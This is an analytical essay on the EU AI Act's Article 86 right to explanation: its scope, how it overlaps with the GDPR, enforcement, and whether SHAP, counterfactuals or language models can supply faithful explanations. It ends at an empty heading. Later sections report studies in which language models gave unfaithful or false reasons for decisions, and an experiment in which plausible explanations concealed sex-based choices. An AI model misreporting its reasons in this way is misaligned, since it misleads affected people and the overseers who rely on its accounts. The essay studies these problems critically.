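The phrase "on the basis of" is the most likely source of disputes. Recital 171 describes decisions based "mainly" on the output, and the legal commentators Feiler and Forgó doubt that the right covers decisions that a system only helped prepare. Hospes and colleagues reply that a recital cannot narrow an article, and that the right applies if the system had any significant influence on the outcome.

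Hospes and colleagues' argument has two weaknesses. The Court of Justice disregards a recital that contradicts an article, but "on the basis of" in Article 86 is vague, so "mainly" in recital 171 could pass as a clarification. They also rely on recital 171 themselves when it helps the person affected. Still, they seem right that Article 86 can apply even when the system doesn't play the main part in a decision. The deployer has to explain the system's role, and there would be less need for that if the system always played the main part.

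Article 86 also assumes that whoever uses the system takes the decision. Suppose a phone company refuses a customer because of a score it bought from a credit agency. The phone company refused her, but the agency is the deployer because it uses the system. Hospes and colleagues would let the customer claim an explanation from the agency, because the Court of Justice held in SCHUFA that producing a decisive score can itself be a decision. That is probably right, but where SCHUFA applies, the agency already owes her an explanation under the GDPR.

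Article 86 does not make clear whether a company can be an "affected person". It refers only to persons, while the duty in Article 26(11) to notify people about high-risk systems refers to natural persons. Hospes and colleagues find arguments on both sides and advise deployers to assume that companies qualify. The question will seldom matter, because most entries in Annex III concern individuals. A small firm refused a loan has no claim even if companies qualify, because the entry on credit scoring leaves out the scoring of companies. A firm that loses a lawsuit after the judge used AI to research the law would have a better argument.

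A decision has legal effects if it creates, changes or ends someone's legal position, for example by refusing them a benefit they are legally entitled to. Commentators disagree about whether a purely financial disadvantage can count as harm to fundamental rights. The legislators deleted "socio-economic well-being" from the draft, which suggests that they did not want every financial loss to count.

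The words "they consider" mean that a woman who pays more for life insurance and suspects discrimination does not have to prove it before asking for an explanation. This makes sense, because the explanation may be her only way of finding out. A court will probably still expect a plausible reason for her suspicion. Hospes and colleagues think that an online fashion shop which uses emotion recognition to personalise its advertising would not normally harm anyone's fundamental rights, but that betting advertisements aimed at a gambling addict might.

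Under Article 86(2), EU or national law can exclude or restrict the right for particular uses. The right may therefore differ between countries, for example if one exempts software that its police use and another does not.

### What the deployer must explain

Explaining the system's role means describing which parts of the work the system did and which parts people did. Hospes and colleagues propose that the deployer state at what stage it used the system and for what purpose, how far the output determined the result, how much freedom the employee had to depart from it, and whether the employee used that freedom in this case. A bank can supply all of this even if its model is opaque. It would also be informative if the bank had to disclose how often its officers overrule the model's score, for example once in a thousand cases.

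The "main elements" are those of the whole decision, not just of the system's output. So if a loan officer refused an application because of a low score and a doubtful employment contract, the bank should mention both. The GDPR's right covers only the automated part of a decision.

Recital 171 adds that the explanation should be clear and meaningful and give people a basis for exercising their rights. Hospes and colleagues infer that a deployer must disclose the data behind the decision and how much each factor counted, because people need this information to correct errors or detect discrimination. The drafting history counts against their inference about the data, because the Parliament's text listed "related input data" and the final text does not.

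They disagree with the legal scholar Philipp Hacker about the weight of each factor. Hacker thinks that Article 86 does not generally require deployers to identify the most influential inputs, except those that belong to the main elements of the decision. For a credit score, that exception would cover most of those inputs, because the main elements of a refusal are hard to distinguish from the factors that lowered the score the most.

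Hospes and colleagues also recommend describing the decision's likely effects and roughly how the algorithm works. Little in the text supports this, and someone refused a loan already knows the effect of the refusal.

Article 86 contains no exception for models that nobody can explain. The Cardiff post concludes that such systems should not be used for high-stakes decisions. Hospes and colleagues are less concerned. They argue that a person needs only enough information to exercise her rights, and that a list of every parameter would confuse her. They expect trade secrets, as under the GDPR, to limit the detail of an explanation but not to justify refusing one completely.

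The article sets no deadline, form or fee for the explanation. Hospes and colleagues suggest borrowing the GDPR's rules, under which a controller must answer free of charge within a month, or within three if the request is complex. This is sensible because many people will invoke both laws in the same letter.

### A rejected applicant

The Ghent company's program ranked Elena 300th of 400 applicants for the job in Milan. Suppose that this time a recruiter opens her application, sees the rank and rejects her a minute later. Because a person looked at the file, the employer can argue that the GDPR's right to an explanation does not apply. Article 86 fits the case much better because Annex III lists recruitment software, losing a job opportunity is a significant effect, and the rank evidently influenced the recruiter.

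Once the high-risk rules apply to the program, Elena could expect an answer like this. The program compared applications with the job description and ranked hers low mainly because of a two-year gap in employment and a lack of experience with Italian tax law. The recruiter saw her rank before her CV and could have invited her anyway, as he did with two other low-ranked applicants. He agreed that her tax experience was too limited.

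Elena can now object that she spent the two years on parental leave. She also knows what to learn before she applies elsewhere. The Cardiff post gives this kind of planning and the discovery of hidden mistakes as the two main reasons for a right to explanation.

The applicant ranked 20th has a weaker claim. The recruiter read the top 40 applications with some care and invited six people. If the recruiter gave weight to the order of the list, the applicant has a right to an explanation under Hospes and colleagues' reading, but probably not if the output has to be the main basis for the decision. If the recruiter never looked at the order, the program only helped this applicant by getting him into the top 40, and the recruiter alone decided to reject him.

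Only the employer knows which of these happened, and it has a reason to say that the recruiter ignored the ranking. The program's logs might show otherwise, but the Act gives applicants no right to see them.

### Patients and exempt systems

Suppose a hospital's software examines a scan and reports a low risk of cancer, so the doctor postpones a biopsy. If the software is a medical device that an outside body must assess, it is high-risk through Annex I, not Annex III. Article 86 therefore does not apply, although health comes first in its list of harms. The Parliament's version would have covered the patient. Under the final text, she depends mainly on national rules about what doctors must tell their patients.

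Annex III includes some uses in healthcare, such as the triage of emergency patients and public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for care. A triage program can also be a medical device. Under the AI Omnibus, systems that fall into both categories go through the assessment procedure for products, but they remain on the Annex III list, so Article 86 should still cover them. The right to an explanation would then extend to a patient whom software sends to the back of the emergency queue but not to one whose scan it misreads, a difference that is hard to justify in principle.

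The right also does not apply if the provider correctly classes its system as exempt from the high-risk rules. Suppose a benefits office uses software that only translates foreign documents, which is a preparatory task. The software translates a monthly wage as a weekly one, and the official refuses the claim because the income seems too high. The mistake caused the refusal, but the claimant has no right to an explanation under Article 86 because an exempt system is not high-risk. National administrative law will usually entitle her to the official's reasons, but the official may not mention the translation.

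AlgoSoc warns that operators may use the exemptions to avoid the Act's safeguards. Wrongly labelling a system as exempt does not change its legal status, so a court could still order an explanation. But the claimant would have to show what the software does, which she needs the explanation to find out. Her more realistic option is to complain to the market surveillance authority, which can demand the provider's assessment.

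### Two references from Bulgaria

The Sofia District Court has twice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union about Article 86. The earlier case is a dispute between the mobile operator Yettel and a customer over charges on automatically generated bills. *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists 17 questions, which the Bulgarian court submitted in November 2024. The court asks whether Article 86 entitles consumers to know which algorithm calculated their bills and what went into it, and whether a judge may demand the source code. It also asks whether lawyers or senior judicial officers with high moral and ethical standards must be involved when companies use such systems in consumer contracts.

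As worded, Article 86 does not cover a phone bill, because Annex III contains no entry for billing and a program that multiplies minutes by a price is not an AI system. The customer has better arguments in consumer law, which most of the Bulgarian court's questions concern. EU law requires contract terms to be plain and intelligible, and the court asks whether that requirement extends to automated bills. It also asks whether Yettel may base its compensation for early termination on the standard monthly fee, although the customer had agreed to a lower promotional one.

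The later case is a dispute between two insurers, DZI and Lev Ins. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the case as pending and sets out the facts and the Sofia court's ten questions. A court expert prepared a report with software that produces automated results or uses elements of AI. He adapted the software to European standards and checked its calculations against his own knowledge. The court wants to know whether such software is high-risk, and whether the expert's check satisfies the right to an explanation or he must account for every calculation.

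Annex III covers AI that helps a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, to research and interpret facts and law. An expert who uses software for insurance calculations does not obviously fit. EU Law Radar suggests applying the test from SCHUFA: whether the court draws strongly on a result that neither it nor the expert produced. This would close the gap, but SCHUFA concerned the meaning of the word "decision", and a court can't as easily extend a list of uses that legislators drew up item by item.

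Article 86 may also not apply in this case because the court takes the decision while the expert uses the software, and because both parties are companies. If the Court of Justice still reaches the question about calculations, its ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggests that an expert would have to make the method intelligible without listing every step, since the Court held that a complete formula is not a meaningful explanation.

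The Court of Justice might not interpret Article 86 in this case. The Sofia court also asks whether it can seek an interpretation of rules that are in force but do not yet apply, and whether the Act covers legal relationships that began earlier and still have effects. If the Court of Justice finds Article 86 irrelevant to the dispute, it need not interpret it.

### What does Article 86 add?

Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, thinks that Article 86 adds little after Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Under Article 86(3), the right applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR now entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and of the result, which covers most of what Article 86 offers. Radtke thinks the duty to explain the system's role is still useful, for example where several AI systems interact and the person wants to bring a product liability claim.

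This is convincing for a fully automated refusal but not for Elena's, in which a recruiter took part. AlgoSoc considers that many decisions people make with a system's help fall outside the GDPR, even after SCHUFA. Its example is fraud detection software that selects benefit claimants for officials to investigate. On this view, Article 86 mainly adds coverage of decisions that people make with the help of AI.

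AlgoSoc sees another gap where a system processes no personal data, such as one that uses aggregated figures. Radtke answers that a decision about a specific person can in principle always be traced back to that person, so personal data is involved. This seems right in nearly all cases. Software may plan a shop's opening hours from sales figures alone, but once it takes a shift away from a named employee, it is processing her personal data.

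If the GDPR does apply, how much of Article 86 still applies is disputed. Hospes and colleagues believe that the two rights can coexist because they differ in their conditions and in what they require. The drafting history suggests otherwise, since the legislators replaced a clause that made the new right independent of the GDPR with one that makes it subordinate to it. The words "to the extent that" point to a compromise in which the GDPR would govern the parts of the explanation it already requires and Article 86 would supply the rest, chiefly the system's role and the employee's own reasons.

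Article 86 applies only where other EU law, such as the GDPR, does not already provide a right to explanation. The EU's consumer credit and platform work directives require explanations of decisions that software merely supports, so borrowers and couriers will need Article 86 less. It should matter most in recruitment, education, public benefits, life and health insurance, and migration. It still applies where national law requires reasons for a decision, because Article 86(3) refers only to EU law.

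Another criticism is that Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. In MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*, the legal scholar Simona Demková gives the example of ETIAS, the EU's system for screening visa-exempt travellers. An officer could tell a refused traveller that a search produced a match and that someone checked it by hand. This would probably satisfy the wording of Article 86, but the traveller could not work out how to defend himself. The officer could not tell him whether the match came from discriminatory profiling, because only the system's provider might know.

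Demková therefore wants authorities to consult the provider, in this case the EU border agency Frontex, before they answer. She bases this on the authorities' duty under EU law to give reasons that allow people to appeal and courts to review the decision. Her argument applies to public authorities but not to a private employer. The Milan employer can ask the Ghent company why the program penalised the gap in Elena's CV, but Article 86 does not oblige the company to reply. Whether it has to reply depends on its contract and on how much Article 13 requires it to disclose.

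BEUC, the European consumer organisation, wants to strengthen the right. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) asks the EU for guidelines under which:

- deployers would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request;
- a deployer that considers itself exempt would have to give reasons within a short, fixed time;
- people could use an explanation to support a complaint to the market surveillance authority;
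- explanations would help people to recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight.

Giving reasons for refusals would probably help the most, because someone who receives no answer cannot tell whether the system is exempt, the recruiter ignored the system or the employer is breaking the law. Guidelines cannot create duties, so they could encourage unprompted explanations but not require them. Information on data quality and testing also goes beyond the "main elements" of a decision about one person. BEUC accepts that new legislation may be necessary if guidelines fail. The AI Omnibus extended the Commission's duty to write guidelines to the deployers' obligations in Article 26, but not to Article 86.

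### Does the right apply yet?

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave before the AI Omnibus. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Two law firms' summaries, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, both say that obligations the Omnibus did not address keep their original dates.

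Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, but Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, does not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027 because it is in Section 1 of Chapter III.

A refused borrower could argue that Article 86 applies despite the delay. The list in Annex III is already public, and Article 86 uses it only to identify systems, whether or not their providers already have to comply with the high-risk requirements. The legislators postponed those requirements but not Article 86. Recital 40 attributes the delay to the lack of standards and national authorities, and a bank can tell a borrower why it refused a loan without either.

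The bank would answer that "high-risk" is a legal status, and that no system can have it until the rule that confers it applies. Without Article 6, the bank also cannot tell which systems on the list are exempt. And until December 2027 it has no right to instructions from its vendor, although it may need them to explain a score. The legislators may have overlooked Article 86, since nothing in recital 40 suggests that they meant the right to explanation to start 16 months before the rules it depends on.

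The bank's argument seems somewhat stronger, mainly because the condition in Article 86 uses a term that only Article 6 defines. But a national court could reasonably decide either way, so a careful deployer would answer requests now.

### Are older systems exempt?

Even a borrower who wins that argument faces Article 111(2), which exempts older systems, including every Annex III system in use today. Read literally, it stops anyone from relying on Article 86 before December 2027, regardless of when Article 86 formally starts to apply. After that, it still exempts deployers of older systems that remain unchanged.

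The exemption can arguably be read more narrowly. In recital 39 the legislators justified it by providers' need for time, and said it spares them additional obligations, requirements and certification. Explaining a refusal does not involve the expense of redesigning a product. The Commission already reads Article 111(2) narrowly for chatbots, which must identify themselves as AI regardless of their age.

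The chatbot example does not help the borrower much, though, because the duty to disclose a chatbot applies to AI of any risk class, while the right in Article 86 exists only for high-risk systems. The exemption also covers "operators", a term that includes deployers. A court would have to depart from the wording to limit the exemption to providers, and it probably would not do so.

The exemption for public authorities' older systems ends in August 2030. After that, if a city refuses someone a benefit, that person should be able to demand an explanation even if the software is old. A job applicant may never get an explanation from a private employer that keeps using an unchanged program. However, if the GDPR covers the decision, its right to an explanation applies regardless of the system's age.

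### Can an authority fine a deployer for refusing?

The large fines for breaking the high-risk rules apply only to the provisions listed in Article 99(4), which include Article 26 but not Article 86. An employer therefore risks the full fine if it never tells applicants about its ranking program, but may not if it tells them and then refuses to explain anything.

A refusal to explain can be punished. Under Article 99(1), as amended, member states must lay down penalties or other enforcement measures for "any infringement" of the Act by operators. They can choose fines, warnings or non-monetary measures, as long as these are effective, proportionate and dissuasive. One country could fine an employer heavily for ignoring Elena's request, while another might only send a warning. Each country also decides how far it can fine its own public bodies.

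The AI Office has wider powers than national authorities. The AI Omnibus allows it to impose the fines in Article 99(4) for breaches of any applicable provision, including those Article 99(4) does not list. But it supervises deployers only if they are also the system's provider or belong to the provider's corporate group. If a company develops a language model, builds a hiring tool on it and uses the tool to recruit its own staff, the AI Office could fine it for refusing to explain a rejection, but it could not fine an accounting firm that bought the same tool.

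This difference makes it hard to argue that national authorities can also use Article 99(4). The legislators saw that the list was incomplete but addressed the problem only for the AI Office. They also added some of the duties in Article 25 to the list but left out Article 86.

A person who gets no explanation can complain to the market surveillance authority or ask a court to order one. Compensation is less certain, because the AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's right to damages. Hospes and colleagues think that Article 86 might count under Austrian law as a rule that protects individuals, in which case a breach could support a claim. The claimant would still have to show what harm the lack of an explanation caused her, which is difficult without knowing what it would have contained.

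Collective action may be more effective. Consumer organisations can enforce the AI Act under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, so one could sue an insurer that refuses to explain its prices to thousands of customers. Job applicants are not consumers and would probably have to sue alone. If the GDPR covers their rejection, they would do better to rely on it, since data protection authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its turnover for withholding the explanation.

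## Whether technical methods can supply the explanations

A lender that has to explain a refusal must first find out what its model did with the applicant's data. Most software for this purpose produces either counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the outcome, or feature attributions, which give each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the output.

### A refused loan

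Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 560 under this formula, which it fitted to past loans:

score = 500 + 2 × income in thousands of euros − 40 × missed payments + 5 × years at the address

Marta earns €30,000, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for four years. She scores 500 + 60 − 40 + 20 = 540, so the lender refuses her. (This example assumes that the formula counts as an AI system.) To calculate attributions, the lender compares her with its average applicant, one input at a time.

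| | Marta | Average applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of euros) | 30 | 35 | −10 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −20 |
| Years at the address | 4 | 6 | −10 |
| Score | 540 | 580 | −40 |

The attributions add up to the 40-point gap between Marta and the average applicant, and the missed payment looks like the main reason. But the result depends on whom the lender compares her with. Another customer earns €25,000, has also missed a payment, has lived in the same house for ten years and just passes with 560. Compared with him, Marta's attributions are +10 for income, 0 for the missed payment and −30 for the address. The missed payment no longer appears among the reasons, although it lowered her score by 40 points. Both calculations are correct, so attributions mean little unless the lender also discloses the comparison.

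The lender could instead give Marta a counterfactual. Without the missed payment she would have scored 580, and with €10,000 more income she would have scored exactly 560. She can't undo a missed payment, but she can check whether the record is right. The income figure gives her something to aim for but no reason to check her payment record.

| Output | Duty it could serve | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
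| The formula | Provider's technical documentation (Article 11) | Reasons that a borrower can follow |
| Attributions | Helping the loan officer interpret the score (Articles 13 and 14); telling Marta how the lender used her data (GDPR) or the main elements of the decision (Article 86) | The pass mark and how to reach it |
| "No missed payment" | Explaining the result so that Marta can contest it (GDPR, Consumer Credit Directive) | The effect of her income and address |
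| "€10,000 more income" | The same, if a court accepts it as enough | The missed payment, which may be an error |

None of these outputs explains the loan officer's part in the decision. Suppose the officer may approve applicants who score at least 530 if they have a good excuse, and Marta wrote to her that she had missed the payment while in hospital. The officer may have rejected the excuse or never read it. Article 86 covers the whole decision, so the bank has to ask the officer which happened. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) similarly argues that when a person has the final say, the applicant also needs to understand how that person used the model's recommendation.

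### When inputs interact

Marta's formula deducts 40 points for a missed payment, whatever she earns. Many models are more complicated. Suppose another lender deducts 60 points from applicants who earn less than €35,000 and have missed a payment, but nothing from those who meet only one of these conditions. Marta loses 60 points, and a comparison applicant who earns €40,000 and has never missed a payment loses none. How much of that difference is due to her income?

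If the lender starts with the comparison applicant and lowers the income first, the score does not change, and adding the missed payment then lowers it by 60 points. If the lender adds the missed payment first, the score drops by 60 only when the income is lowered. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a widely used attribution method based on game theory, averages over all possible orders and gives each input −30. A cruder method starts from Marta's own data and corrects one input at a time. Either correction restores the full 60 points, so this method attributes 60 points to each input, which adds up to twice the actual difference.

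LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) instead generates fictitious applicants similar to Marta, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to their scores. If all of these applicants earn less than €35,000, income makes no difference to their scores, and LIME attributes Marta's result only to the missed payment. If some earn more, LIME attributes it partly to income.

A lender could therefore, without lying, choose the method that gives the least awkward reasons. Marta could not tell, because she sees only the result.

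Günther and colleagues show that SHAP values exactly reflect how a prediction responds to each input only if the model is additive, meaning that it sums separate effects as Marta's original formula does. In one of their examples, a model of heart disease would predict a lower risk for a patient if he were older. A doctor looking at the SHAP values may conclude the opposite, because the values for age rise with age among similar patients. But changing this patient's age also changes the SHAP values of other inputs, which lowers his predicted risk overall.

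### Ten methods scored against the Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to work out which methods suit which articles. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) They reviewed 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and kept ten that at least ten of the surveys cite. All ten can explain any type of model:

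- SHAP and LIME;
- DiCE and CEM, which look for small changes or minimal sets of inputs that decide the outcome;
- Anchors, which finds a short if-then rule that nearly always leads to the same result;
- PDP and ICE, which draw curves of how the output changes with an input, on average (PDP) or person by person (ICE);
- decision trees, RuleFit and RuleSHAP, which imitate the model with readable rules.

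Each method received a score from 1 to 5 on each of seven properties, which fall into three groups: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Robustness means that similar cases get similar explanations and that the explanations are hard to manipulate. Complexity covers how short and how detailed an explanation is.

One author, a legal expert, then decided which properties each article requires. They read Article 86 as requiring faithful, stable and short explanations of a single decision, and Article 11 as requiring a detailed account of the whole model before anyone uses it.

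For each required group, the method's score is a weighted average:

group score = sum of (λ × points ÷ 5) ÷ sum of λ

The weight λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for one that the law partly requires. The compliance score is the unweighted average of the group scores. It is zero if the method explains the wrong thing, such as the model's average behaviour when the law requires reasons for one decision. Under Article 86, SHAP gets 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for brevity, so its compliance score is 0.80.

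| Provision | Best three methods overall |
|---|---|
| Article 86 | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, PDP 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, PDP 0.70 |

SHAP ranks first throughout, but the methods behind it have close scores. By the same formula, CEM and DiCE tie with RuleSHAP under Article 86, and one more point for stability would raise CEM to 0.71, above Anchors. LIME scores 0.40, the lowest of the nine qualifying methods, mainly because its results can change between runs.

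These figures are expert judgments that compare the ten methods with each other, and they are less exact than they look. ChatGPT drafted the points, and Sovrano and colleagues revised every one after reviewing the literature. They found that the rankings held when the legal weights changed by up to 0.2, but this test did not vary the points. They also warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

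Averaging also lets a method make up for false explanations by keeping them short. A method with the lowest possible score for faithfulness and full marks for everything else would score 0.73 under Article 86 and rank second. A court would be unlikely to accept a wrong explanation, however brief and stable, so faithfulness should probably be a minimum requirement.

SHAP's full marks on two of the three faithfulness properties are compatible with the assessment by Günther and colleagues. SHAP divides up a score correctly by its own rules, but the result can still mislead someone who wants to know what would happen if an input changed, which is usually the question that matters to a borrower.

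### Cards that limit what an explanation promises

Suppose the lender tells Marta that she needs €10,000 more income. She finds a job paying €40,000 in another city, moves there and applies again. Her years at her address drop to zero, so she scores 500 + 80 − 40 + 0 = 540, the same as before. If she had stayed at her old address for two more years, a raise of €5,000 would have been enough.

People naturally read more into a counterfactual than it contains. Günther and colleagues list three assumptions: that going beyond the suggested change does no harm, that the advice still holds if other details change a little, and that similar applicants would get similar advice. With a complicated model, all three can be false. For example, an income slightly above the suggested level might turn an approval back into a refusal.

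Their proposed explanation cards would state which of these assumptions hold. Marta's could read: "You need an income of at least €40,000, provided that you stay at your address and miss no further payments. Each extra year there lowers the income you need by €2,500." Marta can't work this out herself, but the lender can because it has the model. Software could fill in most of these cards from a template.

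The proposal rests on a proof by Günther and colleagues that a counterfactual is uninformative about the model's behaviour if it holds neither for small changes around the suggested values nor for applicants close to the original one. In that case the card has to disclose how little the applicant can learn from the advice. Their card for the doctor also gives limits on how far the prediction could move with age. If the limits are far apart, the doctor knows not to read a trend into the SHAP values.

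They suggest that providers supply cards to deployers under Article 13, and that deployers use them to prepare explanations under Article 86. This would fill part of the gap between the two articles. But nobody has tested the cards on users, and a page of conditions may be too much for someone who has just been refused a loan. A card also describes only the current model, so if the lender retrains it next spring, Marta may meet every condition and still be refused.

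### Justification instead of explanation

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that technical explanations don't give borrowers what they need. Developers use attributions and weights to improve their models, but most borrowers can do nothing with them. Górski calls it a "regulatory fiction" to treat providing such material as compliance.

The alternative is a justification. Górski distinguishes the reasons that support a decision from the way someone arrived at it. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects her to describe the mental process that led to her decision. If she relied on an expert, she can't just write that the expert had decided the case. In Górski's view, a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard.

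Górski relies on the Consumer Credit Directive rather than Article 86. Article 18(8) of the directive refers to the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic, and Górski reads this as requiring more than a description of the algorithm.

In Marta's case, the lender would have to identify the missed payment and explain why one late payment justifies a refusal. It would also have to defend counting how long she had lived at her address. This could be difficult, because Article 18(3) limits the assessment to relevant information on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The proposal improves on the technical methods here, because an attribution of −10 shows that the address counted against her but not why it should count at all.

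Its weakness is that good reasons for a decision may not be the ones that produced it. Suppose a model gives women lower scores because it has picked up on their part-time work. The bank could still write Marta a reasonable letter about her missed payment. She would need evidence of what the model did to discover the discrimination, so a justification should come with a faithful technical explanation. Górski allows for this, since staff could draw on technical results for the reasons they give.

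Górski also suggests that large language models could draft the justifications, with a layer of fixed rules to keep them accurate. The success of this approach would depend partly on how reliably such models produce true reasons.

### Are language models' stated reasons true?

Researchers who judge the reasons that language models write distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, and the results can vary with the test, the task and the model.

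An explanation can fail by omitting a factor that influenced the answer or by citing one that did not. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives the example of two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. The model's answer favours the woman by 74% to 26%. If the explanation mentioned only her problem-solving skills, although her age or sex had also influenced the answer, it would be incomplete. For a rejected applicant, an omission is the more worrying failure because it can hide discrimination.

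Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested reasons that can be checked. Small open models chose from four or six candidate answers to quiz questions, such as which film's director died later. They then named a candidate they had rejected and the information missing from its profile, such as the director's date of death. Rastogi added a sentence with that information and asked again. If the stated reason was real, the model should be more likely to choose that candidate than if an irrelevant sentence of similar length had been added.

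In one test with three models and four options, there was a difference, with an odds ratio of 3.57. The difference was not statistically significant for three other models, or for the original three with six options. With six options, even an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when Rastogi added it to the rejected option than to one the model had not mentioned. Part of the effect may therefore come from the new text's position rather than its content.

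About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. A comparable error in recruitment would be rejecting an applicant for lacking a degree that is listed on her CV. However, quiz questions are very different from job applications, and the models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, making them much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. They did for every model, raising prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Very weak models gave poor explanations, but beyond a modest level of ability, larger models did not consistently give more faithful ones.

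These results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Stated reasons are informative on average, which is useful to a company checking its system. But Marta needs the reason for her own refusal, and an average improvement can't assure her that the reason she is given is true. The model may also give a different answer and different reasons if the bank submits the same application twice. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that this variability makes existing tests of faithfulness poorly suited to models' explanations of themselves.

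Models may also explain decisions better to some groups than to others. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) had five models explain fixed decisions on hiring, credit, medical triage and legal risk, changing only details such as the person's name. All eight measures, including length and tone, differed significantly within the 400 pairs. This is weak evidence of bias, because Veldanda measured the size of each difference regardless of direction, and almost any two texts differ somewhat in length. The comparisons that consider direction are mixed. Women's explanations averaged 17 words longer than men's, while Muslims got fewer distinct reasons than Christians. No human readers rated the explanations.

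A bank that pastes a language model's reasons into a refusal letter therefore takes a legal risk, because the GDPR requires it to explain the procedure it actually applied. It could reduce the risk by using the model only to extract facts from the documents and a scorecard to calculate the score. The attributions for the score would then be exact, and Marta could check the extracted facts herself.

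### Do explanations help overseers catch errors?

Even a perfectly faithful explanation helps only if someone reads and understands it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants did not read every explanation in detail, though the researchers had assumed they would. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical credit officer who receives SHAP values for 20 inputs, doesn't understand them and decides income must have been the only reason. The officer then ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending.

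Controlled experiments provide little evidence that explanations help. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Each person made 20 judgments and saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o for each one. Three quarters of the participants also saw the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

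The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. A further analysis suggested that this did not improve accuracy because their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. GPT-4o was no longer a leading model by then, but Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and did not expect a very different outcome.

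The most relevant experiment on hiring is in Kuhl and Bush's *When Bias Backfires* (2025). The paper analysed data from 294 people who played hiring managers and chose between two candidates 60 times: 20 times alone, 20 with an AI recommendation and 20 alone again. When a man competed with a woman, the supposed AI always favoured the same sex. Some participants also saw a counterfactual, for example that the AI would have recommended candidate B if B's education score had been higher.

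Participants followed the AI about 70% of the time when the candidates were similarly qualified, and the explanations did not significantly change this. Only eight of the 294 noticed any systematic bias. In the final phase, people who had seen no explanations leaned towards the sex the AI had favoured, while those who had seen explanations leaned the other way. The explanations may have made people vaguely suspicious, but a bias in the opposite direction is hardly successful oversight. The final-phase result rests on 130 participants.

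The explanations in this experiment were also false. The software chose by sex and then cited a qualification on which the rejected candidate happened to score lower. A higher score for education would not have changed the recommendation. The experiment therefore shows how well a plausible explanation can conceal discrimination, but not whether a faithful one would have exposed it.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, gave people information about bias directly. Forty-eight non-experts decided whether to grant parole, once alone, once with AI recommendations and once with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. They showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the charts than when deciding alone. But the recommendations were balanced by design, and the charts improved fairness only marginally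 over the recommendations alone. The bias figures in the charts came from a random number generator, so the experiment tested the display and not a method for detecting bias.

Most of these participants were not professionals, but professional experience may not help much. In an experiment, 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from this that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The study compared AI systems, not explanations, so it shows only the problem that explanations would have to solve.

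Explanations do help with some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one, explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive texts, which they judged poorly on their own. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations barely helped because they added little to what readers could already see.

For lending, this suggests that an officer who already has Marta's payslips learns little from a chart showing that income lowered her score. A note that the model used last year's income, before a pay rise, could change the officer's decision. The officer may need such a note most when the model is only slightly wrong. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), an experiment on reporting illegal online content, errors close to the right answer reduced people's accuracy more than errors that were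 far off.

Authorities could require evidence of this kind when they check human oversight. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with controlled experiments that compare different explanations. A checklist can confirm that the officer has had training and that the screen shows reasons, but an experiment with deliberately faulty scores would show whether she catches them. The experiment would cost more, but a vendor could run it once for a product that many banks use.

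### Do they help people contest decisions?

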